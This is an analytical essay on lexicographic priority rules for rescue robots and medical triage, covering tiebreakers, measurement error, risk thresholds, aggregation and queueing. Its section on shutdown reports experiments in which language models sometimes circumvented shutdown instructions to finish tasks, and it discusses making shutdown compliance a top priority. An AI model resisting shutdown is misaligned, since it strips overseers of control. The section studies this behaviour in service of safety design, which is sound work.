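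Real values are rarely spread so evenly, and any clustering makes ties more common. The chance of a tie is the sum of the squared probabilities of the levels, which is smallest when all levels are equally likely. If half of all patients share one level and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, two patients tie about 28% of the time. Ties at the top are more common when the agent chooses among many people. With 100 people and ten equally likely levels, about ten people would share the highest level of the first criterion, so the second criterion would almost always help decide who comes first.

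An illustration can make lower-priority criteria seem more influential than they would be in use. In an example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent has four steps to collect rewards, and some positions carry a 0.1 probability of an unsafe outcome each time the agent leaves them. From one position, the agent gives up a high reward because the other direction is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes where the reward is higher. If the agent had to estimate the danger from data, the two estimates would almost never match exactly, and reward would rarely affect its choice.

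A designer could consistently reply that priority should work this way because the lower criteria are only there to break ties, but then a long list of criteria is misleading. Patients who learn that waiting time is the fourth criterion may expect a long wait to help them, but if each criterion has ten equally likely levels, waiting time would decide fewer than one comparison in 1,000.

### Measurement error

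So far A's lead of 0.01 has been a fact. In practice, the agent would have two estimates, and the lead might come from error alone. Suppose each estimate has an independent error that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the agent knows nothing else about the two people. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.071. The probability that the person with the higher estimate really is in more danger is

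Φ(lead / 0.071),

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value.

| Measured lead in urgency | Probability that it has the right sign |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 76% |
| 0.10 | 92% |
| 0.20 | 99.8% |

At a lead of 0.01, the first criterion is hardly better than a coin toss at finding the person in more danger.

An error of 0.05 is realistic for a medical model. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 54-year-old with a brain injury, whose risk of death or severe disability within six months is estimated at 0.59 by a tool called CRASH. The 95% interval is 0.477 to 0.693, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.055. Models built on small samples can have much larger errors. *Stability of clinical prediction models* describes simulated models built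 on 100 people each, where each model's average estimate for one subgroup mostly fell between 0.1 and 0.3. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* calls the instability of predictions for individuals "often severe".

The errors may not be independent, however. If one model assesses both A and B, some of its error will affect both estimates equally and cancel out. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two errors, the probability that the rule picks the right person by its own standard when the lead is 0.01 rises from 56% to 67%, which still leaves a one in three chance of picking the wrong one.

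A small lead can even come from the method of calculation. Riley and colleagues describe a patient who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. His estimated risk is 0.051 when uncertainty about the model's parameters is left out and 0.047 when the calculation averages over it, so the same data lead to different decisions. The choice of method could also change whom a lexicographic rule favors when two people's estimates are that close.

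If nothing else separates the two people, following the measured lead in urgency is better than ignoring it, because 56% is still more than 50%. But B has a measured lead of 0.68 in benefit. Even if each benefit estimate had an error three times as large as the urgency estimates, the probability that B's lead is real would be more than 99.9%. The rule ignores this lead and decides by a difference in urgency that may not exist.

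### What coarser scales achieve

The natural response to both the exchange rate and the noise is a coarser scale. If the agent recorded urgency only as low, medium or high, A and B would tie, and the agent would help B, who would benefit more. Most tiny differences would no longer affect the choice, but one that crossed the boundary between two levels still could.

A coarse scale also discards information. *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) simulated several ventilator protocols on 3,707 admissions to a hospital system in New York State, with one ventilator for every two patients. The protocol using New York's three bands of the SOFA score for organ failure saved 13.2 more lives per 1,000 patients than a lottery, while the one using the full score saved 16.7 more. Small differences in the score therefore carried some useful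 information on average, even if many single comparisons were close to chance.

The small number of bands can explain only part of why New York's version did worse, although Herington and colleagues suggest it as the reason. Ranking patients by eight age bands saved 28.7 lives per 1,000, far more than ranking them by the full SOFA score, which has 23 levels, so the choice of criterion mattered more than the number of levels. The simulation also assumed that every patient without a ventilator died, and it left out the later reassessments that New York's guidelines require.

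Where a designer draws the lines can also matter a great deal. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied New York's guidelines and White and Lo's to 40,439 past admissions of patients who had received ventilators. New York's put 9% of the admissions in the lowest priority category and White and Lo's put 4% there, but only 1.6% were in that category under both. Of the patients White and Lo's guidelines ranked lowest, 56% had survived to leave hospital.

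Some protocols group scores into bands, then bring the small differences back through a tiebreaker. *COVID-19*, a review of instruments for allocating ventilators, lists the raw priority score among the tiebreakers in use. If the raw score is the first tiebreaker, the bands have no effect, because sorting by band and then by score gives the same order as sorting by score alone. The bands affect the order only if the designer puts a different tiebreaker first.

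### The argument against tiebreakers

When a priority band is wide, the tiebreaker decides many cases. In Herington and colleagues' data, average SOFA scores were below 4 in each of the three racial groups they compared, while New York's top priority band covered scores from 0 to 7. More than half of each group must therefore have been in that band, and New York's protocol chose among them by lottery. Other protocols break ties by age or occupation. Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023) argue in *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting* that they should not.

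Jølstad and Gustavsson distinguish two roles for a tiebreaker. It can keep a choice impartial, as a lottery does when two people have equally strong claims, or it can give some influence to a factor that designers consider relevant but not important enough for the main criteria. One proposal they discuss would allocate livers for transplant by medical need and waiting time, and break ties by how responsible each patient was for their own illness. They accept lotteries as a way to keep a choice impartial, but raise two problems for tiebreakers like responsibility.

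A designer who uses a factor only to break ties needs to explain why it should not matter otherwise. For example, a designer may think the reasons for considering age slightly outweigh the reasons against, such as the risk of ageism, and so want age to count for a little. Giving age a small weight alongside the main criteria would do that. As a tiebreaker, age has no influence on most decisions and fully determines the rest. How many it determines depends on how often the other criteria produce ties. Australian guidelines from the pandemic sorted patients into only two groups, high and low priority, and suggested past disadvantage and work in health care as ways to choose within the high group. With so many ties, supposedly minor factors could decide a large share of cases.

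The second problem is that the case for a lottery is strongest when two people tie, because a lottery respects their equal claims by giving each the same chance. A factor too weak to count against even the smallest difference in need or benefit seems unlikely to outweigh this reason for a lottery. A designer who sees no reason to hold one would have to keep adding factors, each less important than the last, whenever two patients tied on the existing tiebreakers as well. Jølstad and Gustavsson conclude that every factor worth considering belongs among the main criteria, and that lotteries should settle any remaining ties.

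They report that about half of 26 US state ventilator guidelines include tiebreakers, but the survey they cite, *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020), lists them for 16 of the 26. Six states use age, five consider who arrived first, and two favour health workers or other key workers. In 11 of the 16, the tiebreakers include a fact about the patient, such as age, occupation or prognosis. The other five rely on a lottery, order of arrival or a choice between the two. The argument against tiebreakers would therefore affect many existing protocols, though not all 16.

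One practical reply is that nobody knows exactly how much age should count, so using it only to break ties limits the damage if the designer has overvalued it. Jølstad and Gustavsson answer that leaving out a relevant factor can also put patients in the wrong order, and that the practical reply gives no reason to prefer age to a lottery.

The 9-3-1 coding is a better answer to the first problem. Jølstad and Gustavsson hold that a tiebreaker's value must be either infinitesimal or lexically below the other values. On a coarse scale, an ordinary small value also works. The coding's third criterion has a weight of 1 and contributes to every score, but it changes the ranking only between people who tie on the first two. So a designer can say that age always matters, but never as much as one step on the main scale.

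This reply works only if the people within a band are about equal on the main criteria. *Winning the Lottery* (Sohmer, Fridman and colleagues, 2025) applied six protocols to nine invented patients who needed the last three ventilators. Under New York's protocol, four patients with SOFA scores of 2, 4, 5 and 6 tied, and a tiebreaker determined which of them went without. If the difference between 2 and 6 matters more than the tiebreaker does, the protocol should have used that difference first, and the designer's defence of a small weight is then a reason to use a finer scale.

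Public support is another possible defence. In *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens*, most participants wanted to prioritise people who still had stages of life ahead of them. But some of them reasoned that younger patients do better in intensive care, a benefit the clinical criteria should already cover. *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* gives two more reasons for caution about using public values to break ties. Those values may already have shaped the main criteria, so using them again would count them twice. Anyone who relies on them also has to explain why public agreement makes one allocation better than another.

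Jølstad and Gustavsson concede that people dislike using lotteries for such decisions, and that drawing lots could distress the staff who have to do it. *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources* objects that decision-makers often cannot establish that two claims are equally strong, because the strength of a claim depends on many factors whose combined effect is hard to judge. But using age or occupation as a tiebreaker raises the same difficulty, since someone must first decide that two patients are tied.

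## What does the rule do when outcomes are uncertain?

In the cases so far, the agent knew who needed help and where. A rescue robot often has to choose between places before it knows what it will find. Suppose it can reach only one of two sites. At the first, there is a 1% chance that someone is in mortal danger, and the robot would save that person if it went. At the second, twenty people certainly have broken limbs, and the robot could splint them all. If mortal danger has absolute priority over injury, the robot should go to the first site if it knows that someone is dying there, and to the second if it knows that nobody is. But the order of the criteria doesn't settle where it should go when the chance is 1%.

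### Expected values, level by level

One way to extend the rule is to keep a separate tally for each level of priority. An option's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Lexicographic expected value theory works out this average once for each level i:

EVᵢ(A) = Σ P(O | A) × uᵢ(O),

where the sum runs over every outcome O that option A could have, and uᵢ(O) is the value of that outcome at level i. The agent compares its options on the first level and turns to the second only if they tie. In the example, deaths belong to the first level and untreated fractures to the second.

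| Option | Expected deaths | Expected untreated fractures |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the first site | 0 | 20 |
| Go to the second site | 0.01 | 0 |

The robot goes to the first site, because 0 expected deaths is better than 0.01. It would do the same if 20,000 people had broken limbs, or if the chance of finding someone in mortal danger were one in a million. At 1%, the choice isn't obviously wrong, because some people would accept the result: over 100 such choices, the robot would save about one life and leave 2,000 fractures untreated. At one in a million, it would leave 20 million fractures untreated for each life saved.

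The choice can also depend on a risk nobody considered. An untreated fracture occasionally kills, for instance through bleeding or infection. If each of the twenty people had more than a 0.05% chance of dying without a splint, going to the first site would lead to more than 0.01 expected deaths, so the robot would go to the second site. The pain and disability from the fractures would still not affect its choice.

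### Permissiveness and risk

In *Moral Priorities under Risk*, Chad Lee-Stronach (2018) defended absolute priorities against three problems that arise when outcomes are uncertain: permissiveness, risk and agglomeration.

If designers put everything on one scale and make a death infinitely bad, their rule permits too much. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives the example of a doctor choosing among three medicines for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but their chances of killing the patient are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite loss is an infinite loss, so the medicines come out equally bad and the doctor may choose any of them. Lee-Stronach avoids this by comparing expected values level by level. A death then counts as a loss of 1 on the first level, so the medicines have expected losses of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 on that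 level, and the doctor must choose the third.

This remedy gives up continuity, an axiom of standard expected utility theory. Continuity applies to any good, middling and bad outcome, such as perfect health, a headache and death. It requires that at some probability of death, a gamble between health and death is exactly as good as the headache. In the level-by-level theory no such probability exists, because any chance of death, however small, makes the gamble worse than the headache.

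Many people would take a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, even though the drive might have a one in ten million chance of killing someone. Level-by-level comparison forbids the drive, and would still forbid it if a million friends had headaches. The robot that always goes to the first site follows the same rule.

Lee-Stronach's response is to ignore any outcome that is sufficiently improbable. The threshold can vary with what is at stake and how much time the agent has. With a simple threshold of 2%, the robot would ignore the 1% chance and splint the twenty broken limbs. Most people would probably prefer that result, but thresholds create the problem of agglomeration, in which an agent can be allowed to take each of several risks but not all of them together.

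### Ten sites below the cut-off

Philosophers first argued about this problem in connection with killing. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) imagined a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop him is to shoot him, and it is uncertain whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose it is always wrong to kill an innocent person but permissible to kill a deliberate attacker. One answer is that the prohibition applies only if the probability that he is innocent exceeds some threshold. Jackson and Smith objected that, with two such killings, the probability of innocence could be below the threshold for each person while the probability of killing at least one innocent person was above it.

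Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) extended the argument to every theory that gives one reason absolute priority over another. Such a theory can treat any chance of the higher reason as decisive, which sends the robot to the first site however small the chance. It can require certainty, but a robot is almost never certain, so the priority would almost never apply. Or it can set a threshold in between, which leads to the agglomeration problem. Huemer's example closest to rescue is a donor who believes that one artistic masterpiece outweighs any amount of poverty relief. Two artists need $10,000 each, and each has slightly less than the threshold chance of producing a masterpiece. Each gift is a mistake on its own, because the money should go to the poor, but giving to both artists is required because their combined chance passes the threshold.

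The robot can end up in the same position. Suppose its cut-off is 1% and it visits ten sites, each with an independent 0.5% chance that someone inside is in mortal danger. At each site it can either search the ruins or treat people outside who have broken limbs. The risk at each site is below the cut-off, so the robot never searches. The chance that it has left at least one person to die is then 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. This is above the cut-off, so if the robot had chosen at the start between searching all ten sites and searching none, it would have had to search them all.

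A designer could have the robot keep a running total of the risk from skipped sites. Skipping two sites creates a risk of just under 1%, and skipping a third would raise it to about 1.5%. The robot would therefore skip the first two and search the third, although the three sites are identical. It would also have to search every later site, as if there were no cut-off.

Huemer raises similar objections using criminal trials. Suppose the acceptable risk of punishing an innocent person is 1%, and courts convict only when a defendant's chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or one in 100,000. If a million convictions all fell just below this limit, about ten innocent people would be convicted, and the chance of convicting at least one would be almost 100%. Applying the 1% limit to the running total of risk would therefore rule out almost any system of criminal justice in a large society,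 however careful.

It is also unclear whose risks the total should include. If each robot counts only its own, ten robots with one site each are allowed to skip all ten, whereas a single robot covering all ten is allowed to skip only two. If a robot also counts the risks that others have taken, it may have to leave people with broken limbs because another robot skipped a site the day before.

In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008), Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defended deontology against Jackson and Smith. Deontological theories prohibit certain acts even when those acts would have better results. The defense appeals to individualism, the idea that morality should consider people's claims one person at a time, so the threshold applies to the risk that each person faces. If each of the ten sites could hold only one person, nobody faces a risk above 0.5%, and the robot may skip all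 ten whether it decides step by step or all at once.

This removes the inconsistency, except where several acts put the same person at risk. But it doesn't account for how many people share a risk. Huemer points out that with a limit of 10% per person, a soldier would have to destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, rather than shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. A rescue robot with a limit of 1% could make a comparable mistake. If one of 200 people in a building is certainly dying but nobody knows which, each has a 0.5% chance of being that person, so the robot could ignore the death.

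### Dividing one risk into many

A cut-off can fail even in a single choice, because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely the agent describes it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone is trapped in a building with twenty rooms, and each room is equally likely. A robot that ignores risks below 1% will take the 10% risk into account if it treats the building as one place. If it assesses each room separately, it will find twenty risks of 0.5% and ignore them all.

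Martin Smith shows how hard it is to decide how finely to divide outcomes. In his example, an agent can give a friend with a headache one pill from a pile of 10 million, and it ignores any outcome with a probability below one in 5 million. If one pill is poisonous, the agent ignores the danger. If ten are, it ignores the danger if they count as ten separate outcomes, but not if they count as one. Grouping equally bad outcomes seems sensible, and would make the agent take the ten pills seriously. But if the first pill would kill one person, the second two people, and so on, the outcomes are no longer equally bad, so the agent would separate them and ignore a greater danger. Dividing outcomes as finely as possible is worse still, because each of the 10 million pills then has a probability below the cut-off, and the agent ignores every possible outcome, leaving none to use in its calculation.

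Lee-Stronach avoids this last result by ignoring an outcome only if it is much less probable than the most likely outcome of the same option, so at least one outcome always remains. But Smith proves that, under standard mathematical assumptions, a more detailed description can still change which outcomes the agent ignores, and therefore what it should do.

Smith's own solution is to decide what to ignore by how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a working car would need an explanation, such as a brake failure. Drawing a poisonous pill at random from a pile that contains one would not. The abnormality of "X or Y" equals that of whichever is less abnormal:

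ab(X or Y) = min(ab(X), ab(Y)).

Splitting an outcome into parts therefore can't make every part abnormal enough to ignore. Finding a person in one particular room needs no more explanation than finding one somewhere in the building, so the level of detail on the robot's map no longer matters. The agent sets aside the abnormal outcomes, then uses ordinary probabilities for the rest.

This approach has problems too. If one person is trapped in a randomly chosen house among a million, finding them in any given house would need no special explanation. The robot would therefore have to search one of those houses before treating any number of broken limbs, which is the problem of risk again. The approach can also let an agent ignore likely deaths. A fatal crash somewhere in 100 million short drives is no less abnormal than one on a single drive, so an agent could ignore it, even though about ten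 such crashes would be expected if each drive had a one in ten million chance of one.

### Rounding the expected harm

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training AI systems to obey absolute constraints, such as a duty not to kill, and handles risk by rounding. The agent calculates the expected seriousness of each option's breach of duty, so a 1% chance of killing one person counts as 0.01. It rounds these figures to the nearest multiple of some number n, which depends on the context, and chooses the option with the smallest rounded breach. If options tie, it chooses the one with the highest unrounded expected value. Deaths also affect this value, so a small risk of killing counts against an option even when it rounds to zero.

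Rounding the expected harm takes account of how many people are at risk. Suppose the robot has a duty to save people in mortal danger, and n is 0.02. A 0.5% chance that one person is dying gives 0.005 expected deaths, which rounds to zero. If there is the same chance that 100 people are dying, the expected number of deaths is 0.5, which is too large to round to zero. A rule that ignored every probability below 1% would ignore the danger in both cases.

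The rounding rule also helps when every option carries a serious risk. If the chance that someone is dying is 30% at one site and 30.5% at another, a robot with a simple cut-off must go to the second, even if the first also has twenty people with broken limbs. The rounding rule treats both risks as 30%, so the robot can go to the first site and treat the fractures as well. Tiny differences still matter near a rounding boundary, such as the difference between 30.9% and 31.1%. Barrington accepts this, arguing that an agent that always let benefits justify a little more risk would simply be maximising expected value.

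But rounding doesn't solve the problem of the ten sites. Each site counts as 0.005 and rounds to zero, even though the ten together count as 0.05, which does not. Barrington recognises this difficulty in a footnote about splitting an act that is certain to kill into a series of acts that each carry a small part of the risk. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk. If n fell to 0.005 after the first skipped site, for instance, the next one would no longer round to zero. This amounts to keeping a running total, and a designer would still have to decide whose risks count and whether the total ever resets.

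Rounding can also make a choice depend on ignorance. In Barrington's example, Ronnie must not kill, but he has no duty to rescue anyone. He is pointing a 100-chamber revolver with one bullet at Amber. If the loaded chamber is in line, firing will kill her, but not firing will cause many other people to die. If an empty chamber is in line, firing will only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger. The 1% chance of killing her rounds to zero, so Ronnie should fire if enough lives are at stake. Yet if he knew the chamber was loaded, his duty would forbid firing, and if he knew it was empty, he would have no reason to fire. An agent built this way could therefore save more lives by not checking the chamber first. Its choice violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that if an option is right whichever way an unknown fact turns out, it is right before the fact is known. Barrington accepts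 the violation as a consequence of absolute duties.

Training such an agent would mean rewarding it for avoiding unacceptable risks as well as for good results. Barrington suggests, for example, penalising a system for prescribing a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient survives and the headache goes away. An alternative is to train one module to propose actions and another to veto those that are too risky.

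### Shutdown as a top priority

An absolute priority is easier to apply when the agent can be nearly certain whether it is complying. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that this applies to obeying an instruction to shut down. It cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented shutdown to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over what a user writes.

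The argument for a lexicographic order starts with an agent that adds up the value of its tasks and receives a bonus for obeying the shutdown instruction. The bonus must be larger than anything the agent could gain by disobeying. If the agent may have any number of tasks, no fixed bonus is always large enough. An infinite bonus would be large enough, but adding any finite task value to it still gives infinity, so the agent could no longer tell a useful way of complying from a useless one. Recording compliance and task value as separate levels solves both problems.

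According to the paper, the same structure is much harder to use for a rule such as "do not kill". Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that followed the rule strictly might refuse to drive to get coffee. A shutdown instruction is clearer, and designers can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready to take over when an autopilot shuts down.

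This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but only if the duty stays narrow. The model assumes that the agent knows whether it has received the instruction and can choose directly whether to obey. If the duty also required the agent to stay reachable for future instructions, a robot would have to consider the chance of losing its signal in a tunnel. Under a strict order, even a one in a million chance would keep the robot out of the tunnel if another route had a smaller chance of signal loss.

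### Large values without a fixed order

Huemer concludes that the simplest solution is to give up absolute priority. If a reason would have the finite weight W under certainty, a probability p of it has the weight p × W. Suppose a death has a weight of 21 and an untreated fracture a weight of 1. When outcomes are certain and at most twenty people have fractures, a robot using these weights always puts a life first, as it would under the lexicographic rule. But a 1% chance of a death has a weight of only 0.21, so the robot goes to the twenty people with broken limbs. A death would need a weight above 2,000 for the robot to go to the first site. Two agents that make all the same choices when outcomes are certain can therefore choose differently when outcomes are uncertain.

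Even with finite values, a small probability can dominate a decision. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room, it can see a collapsed person who will die without help. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home, so the robot could save two people on average by going there.

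The robot is unsure which of two moral theories is correct. Utilitarianism, in this example, counts expected lives and favours the left-hand room. The robot's version of deontology includes a duty to save a person in immediate danger and strongly favours the right-hand room. The robot has 99% confidence in utilitarianism and 1% in deontology, and it averages their verdicts, weighted by its confidence in each.

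| Option | Utilitarianism (99%) | Deontology (1%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right-hand room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes to the right-hand room, following deontology, the theory in which it has almost no confidence. It would do the same at any confidence in deontology above one in 9,001. Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism. It resembles the behaviour of the robot that always goes to the site with a remote chance of mortal danger, but here higher utilitarian stakes could change the choice. If utilitarianism rated the left-hand room about 91 points better instead of one, the average would favour that room. Under a lexicographic order with deontology on top, no number of utilitarian points would change the robot's choice.

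The result depends heavily on the numbers used to represent each theory, and on the assumption that both theories use the same scale. Szabo and colleagues propose replacing the average with a method less sensitive to extremes, such as a trimmed mean, which discards some of the highest and lowest values, or a median weighted by confidence. They prove that the median is not fanatical at all. In the example, it gives −1 for the left-hand room and −2 for the right, so the robot goes left. But with only two theories, the median is always the value given by the theory with more than half of the robot's confidence. At 51% confidence in utilitarianism, the robot would still go left, however extreme the deontological values were.

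## What happens with groups of people and repeated choices?

A rule that ranks individuals doesn't determine how to choose between groups. Suppose an agent can drive to only one of two collapsed buildings. The first contains one person with an urgency of 0.81, and the second contains fifty people with an urgency of 0.80 each. Help would lower each person's risk of dying by 0.70, so the agent would save an average of 0.7 lives in the first building or 35 in the second. The rule ranks the person in the first building above each of the fifty, but a designer still has to decide whether that puts the first building above the second.

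### Three ways to rank groups

The simplest method is to compare the most urgent member of each group. An agent may do this without anyone planning it, if its software ranks all 51 people on one list and sends it to whoever is at the top. It would then drive to the one person even if the second building held 5,000.

A designer could instead count how many people each group has at the highest level of urgency found in either group, and move down a level if the counts are equal. The first building has one person at 0.81 and the second has none, so the agent again goes to the one person. Or the designer could add up each criterion over the group and compare the totals in order of priority. Total urgency is 0.81 in the first building and 40 in the second, so the agent goes to the fifty people.

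The results also depend on how finely the agent records urgency. If it uses bands of a tenth, 0.80 and 0.81 count as equal.

| Method | Choice with urgency in hundredths | Choice with urgency in tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Most urgent member | the one | tie |
| Number at the highest level | the one | the fifty |
| Totals, criterion by criterion | the fifty | the fifty |

All three methods agree with the original rule when each group has a single member, so the ranking of persons gives no reason to prefer one method over another.

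Comparing totals is the most plausible way to choose between groups, but adding up urgency can lead to very bad choices. A group of 82 people who each have a 1% risk of dying has a total urgency of 0.82, so an agent that puts urgency first would choose them over a person or group with an urgency of 0.81. It would do so even if it could help none of the 82, because it considers benefit only when urgency is tied. Putting benefit first avoids this, since the agent then maximises the expected number of lives saved. It doesn't settle whether many small claims should ever add up to more than one large claim.

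### Should the numbers count?

The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that the number of people who could be saved should not in itself count. If he could save either five strangers or one, he would toss a coin, giving each of the six a 50% chance. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* recounts that he asked for whom five deaths are worse than one, as most people say they are. Each of the six stands to lose only one life. According to *A New Taurek Problem*, he would still toss the coin with 500 people on one side, and John T. Sanders restates the argument for one person against ten billion. Everyone in the two buildings would gain equally from help, so Taurek's reasoning suggests a coin toss there too.

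Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, pointed out a further consequence of Taurek's argument. Suppose a bystander can save either X's life or Y's arm. Taurek reasoned that Y would be allowed to save his own arm, and that the bystander's duty must be the same as Y's. It follows that the bystander has no duty to save X's life rather than Y's arm, which few people would accept. The claim that the two have the same duty is doubtful, because Y may be allowed to favour his arm only because it is his. A rescue robot would not be saving its own arm, so it could not rely on that permission. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes a more moderate view, that numbers matter but giving everyone a chance can sometimes matter more, as when the choice is between saving a million people and saving a million and one.

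T. M. Scanlon's contractualism also considers people one at a time, but it doesn't lead to a coin toss. On this view, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Individuals object to a principle on their own behalf, so Scanlon compared their objections one by one rather than adding them up. In his World Cup case, a technician in a television station is suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a match for millions of viewers. Scanlon held that the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

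The implication for the two buildings depends on whether urgency or benefit determines the strength of a claim. If urgency determines it, the person at 0.81 has the strongest claim and wins, and the main objection is that fifty claims of almost the same strength count for nothing. If benefit determines it, all 51 claims are equal. Scanlon argued that numbers can then break the tie, because an extra person on one side could reasonably reject a principle on which their presence made no difference. Frances Kamm reached a similar result by pairing off equal claims on the two sides and choosing the side with claims left over. But in a case of Kamm's with 1,000 people on one side and 1,001 on the other, a single person settles the outcome for everyone, and the 1,000 have no chance of being helped.

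Alex Voorhoeve proposed a middle course, limited aggregation, which adds up claims only if they are relevant. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim on the other side. The test is whether the person with the weaker claim would be morally allowed to help themselves rather than a stranger with the stronger one. Someone with an urgency of 0.80 may surely save themselves before a stranger at 0.81, so the fifty claims add up and the agent goes to the second building. A football fan may not leave a stranger in agony to keep watching a match, so the viewers' claims never add up against the technician's.

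Limited aggregation can produce a circular ranking when there are more than two groups. Suppose an agent can save one person from death, 50 people from paralysis or 5,000 people from a broken leg. Suppose also that paralysis is relevant to death, and a broken leg is relevant to paralysis but not to death. In pairwise comparisons, the 50 come before the one, the 5,000 come before the 50, and the one comes before the 5,000. The agent could avoid the circle by testing every claim against the strongest one present. It would then ignore the broken legs and help the 50. But if another robot rescued the dying person first, the agent would switch to the 5,000. Its choice between the other two groups would therefore depend on whether a person it was not going to help still needed rescuing.

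van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, concludes that every version of this approach works only with two groups of claimants, including a more precise version that matches claims in sequence. The thesis recommends that followers of Scanlon stop limiting aggregation and instead balance it against other values, even though this means giving up Scanlon's reason for rescuing the technician. An agent at a disaster usually has more than two places to go, so the limit is a serious one for it.

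### The lexitarian rule

A designer can let claims of the same kind add up without letting them outweigh claims of a higher-priority kind. *Lexitarian Population Ethics* (Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa, 2026) proposes a rule for comparing whole populations that is utilitarian within each level of priority and lexicographic between levels. The paper's main application is economic policy, where a planner might put food on the first level and self-fulfilment on the second. The planner could then reduce some people's food to improve other people's, but could never trade anyone's food for art classes.

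The rule describes a population by how many people are in each position, such as "has enough food". Let I(p) be the number of people in position p in population I, and let u(p) be the value of that position. The total at level k is

Uₖ(I) = Σ I(p) × u(p),

where the sum covers the positions at that level. The planner then compares the totals of two populations lexicographically, starting with the first level.

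Rusonik and colleagues prove that a planner's preferences take this form if and only if they meet four conditions:

1. The planner can rank any two populations, and the rankings are transitive.
2. Adding the same people to both populations never changes which is better.
3. Having a population is never worse than having none.
4. If K is better than L, enough copies of K and L will outweigh any difference between two other populations, provided that all the positions involved are comparable.

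Two positions are comparable if helping enough people in either position would be at least as good as helping one person in the other. The planner's own judgements therefore determine the levels. If the planner judges that no number of opera tickets could make up for leaving one child hungry, food and opera belong on different levels.

In the example of the two buildings, suppose a designer makes each person's chance of survival the first level. Helping the one person adds 0.70 to the total and helping the fifty adds 35, so the agent goes to the fifty. It also has no reason to go to 82 people it cannot help, because going there would add nothing. The lexitarian rule is also less extreme than leximin. If the poorest person lives on 400 grams of rice a day, leximin forbids cutting this to 390 grams, however much food the cut would provide for millions of others, while the lexitarian rule can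 allow the cut.

The planner's choices depend heavily on how the designer describes positions. Suppose each position describes a whole person, and everyone who has enough food is on the first level, with a value of 10, or 11 if they also take a trip into space. Letting one person starve lowers the first-level total by 10, but giving space trips to eleven well-fed people raises it by 11, so the planner would let the person starve to provide the trips. To prevent this, Rusonik and colleagues use separate positions for separate needs, with each person's food on the first level and their space trip on the second. The drawback is that a space trip now has the same value for a starving person as for a well-fed one.

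The lower levels also rarely affect the choice, because totals over thousands of people are even less likely to tie than the values of two individuals. Rusonik and colleagues reply that planners can measure needs only roughly, so a government could fund an opera with sums too small to make a noticeable difference to food or health. But the combined effect of many such grants could be noticeable, much as small risks added up across the ten sites. When outcomes are uncertain, the rule weights each level's totals by their probabilities, so a remote chance of saving a life still comes before any number of broken limbs.

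### What strict priority does to a queue

So far the agent has made one choice at a time. If it applies the same priority order all day, people near the bottom can wait for hours.

Suppose a single robot treats people one at a time. They arrive at random, and treatment times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes. Urgent cases arrive at a rate of 0.06 a minute and less urgent ones at 0.03. Multiplying these rates by ten minutes gives loads of 0.6 and 0.3, so the robot is busy 90% of the time. It always takes an urgent case next if one is waiting, but it never interrupts a treatment. The textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) sets out this standard model for any number of priority classes.

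An arriving person first waits for the robot to finish any treatment in progress. The robot is busy with probability 0.9, and the remaining treatment time then averages ten minutes, because an exponential treatment time has the same expected remainder however long it has already lasted. This part of the wait therefore averages 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes.

An urgent person also waits for the urgent people already in the queue. Let W₁ be the mean wait for urgent cases. The average number of them in the queue is their arrival rate times their mean wait, or 0.06W₁, and each takes ten minutes. So

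W₁ = 9 + 0.6W₁,

which gives W₁ = 9 / 0.4 = 22.5 minutes.

A less urgent person waits for everyone already in the queue, and then for every urgent person who arrives in the meantime. If W₂ is their mean wait, then

W₂ = 9 + 0.6W₁ + 0.3W₂ + 0.6W₂.

The first two terms add up to 22.5, so W₂ = 22.5 / 0.1 = 225 minutes. Under first come, first served, everyone waits for whoever is already there, so W = 9 + 0.9W and the mean wait is 90 minutes for both groups.

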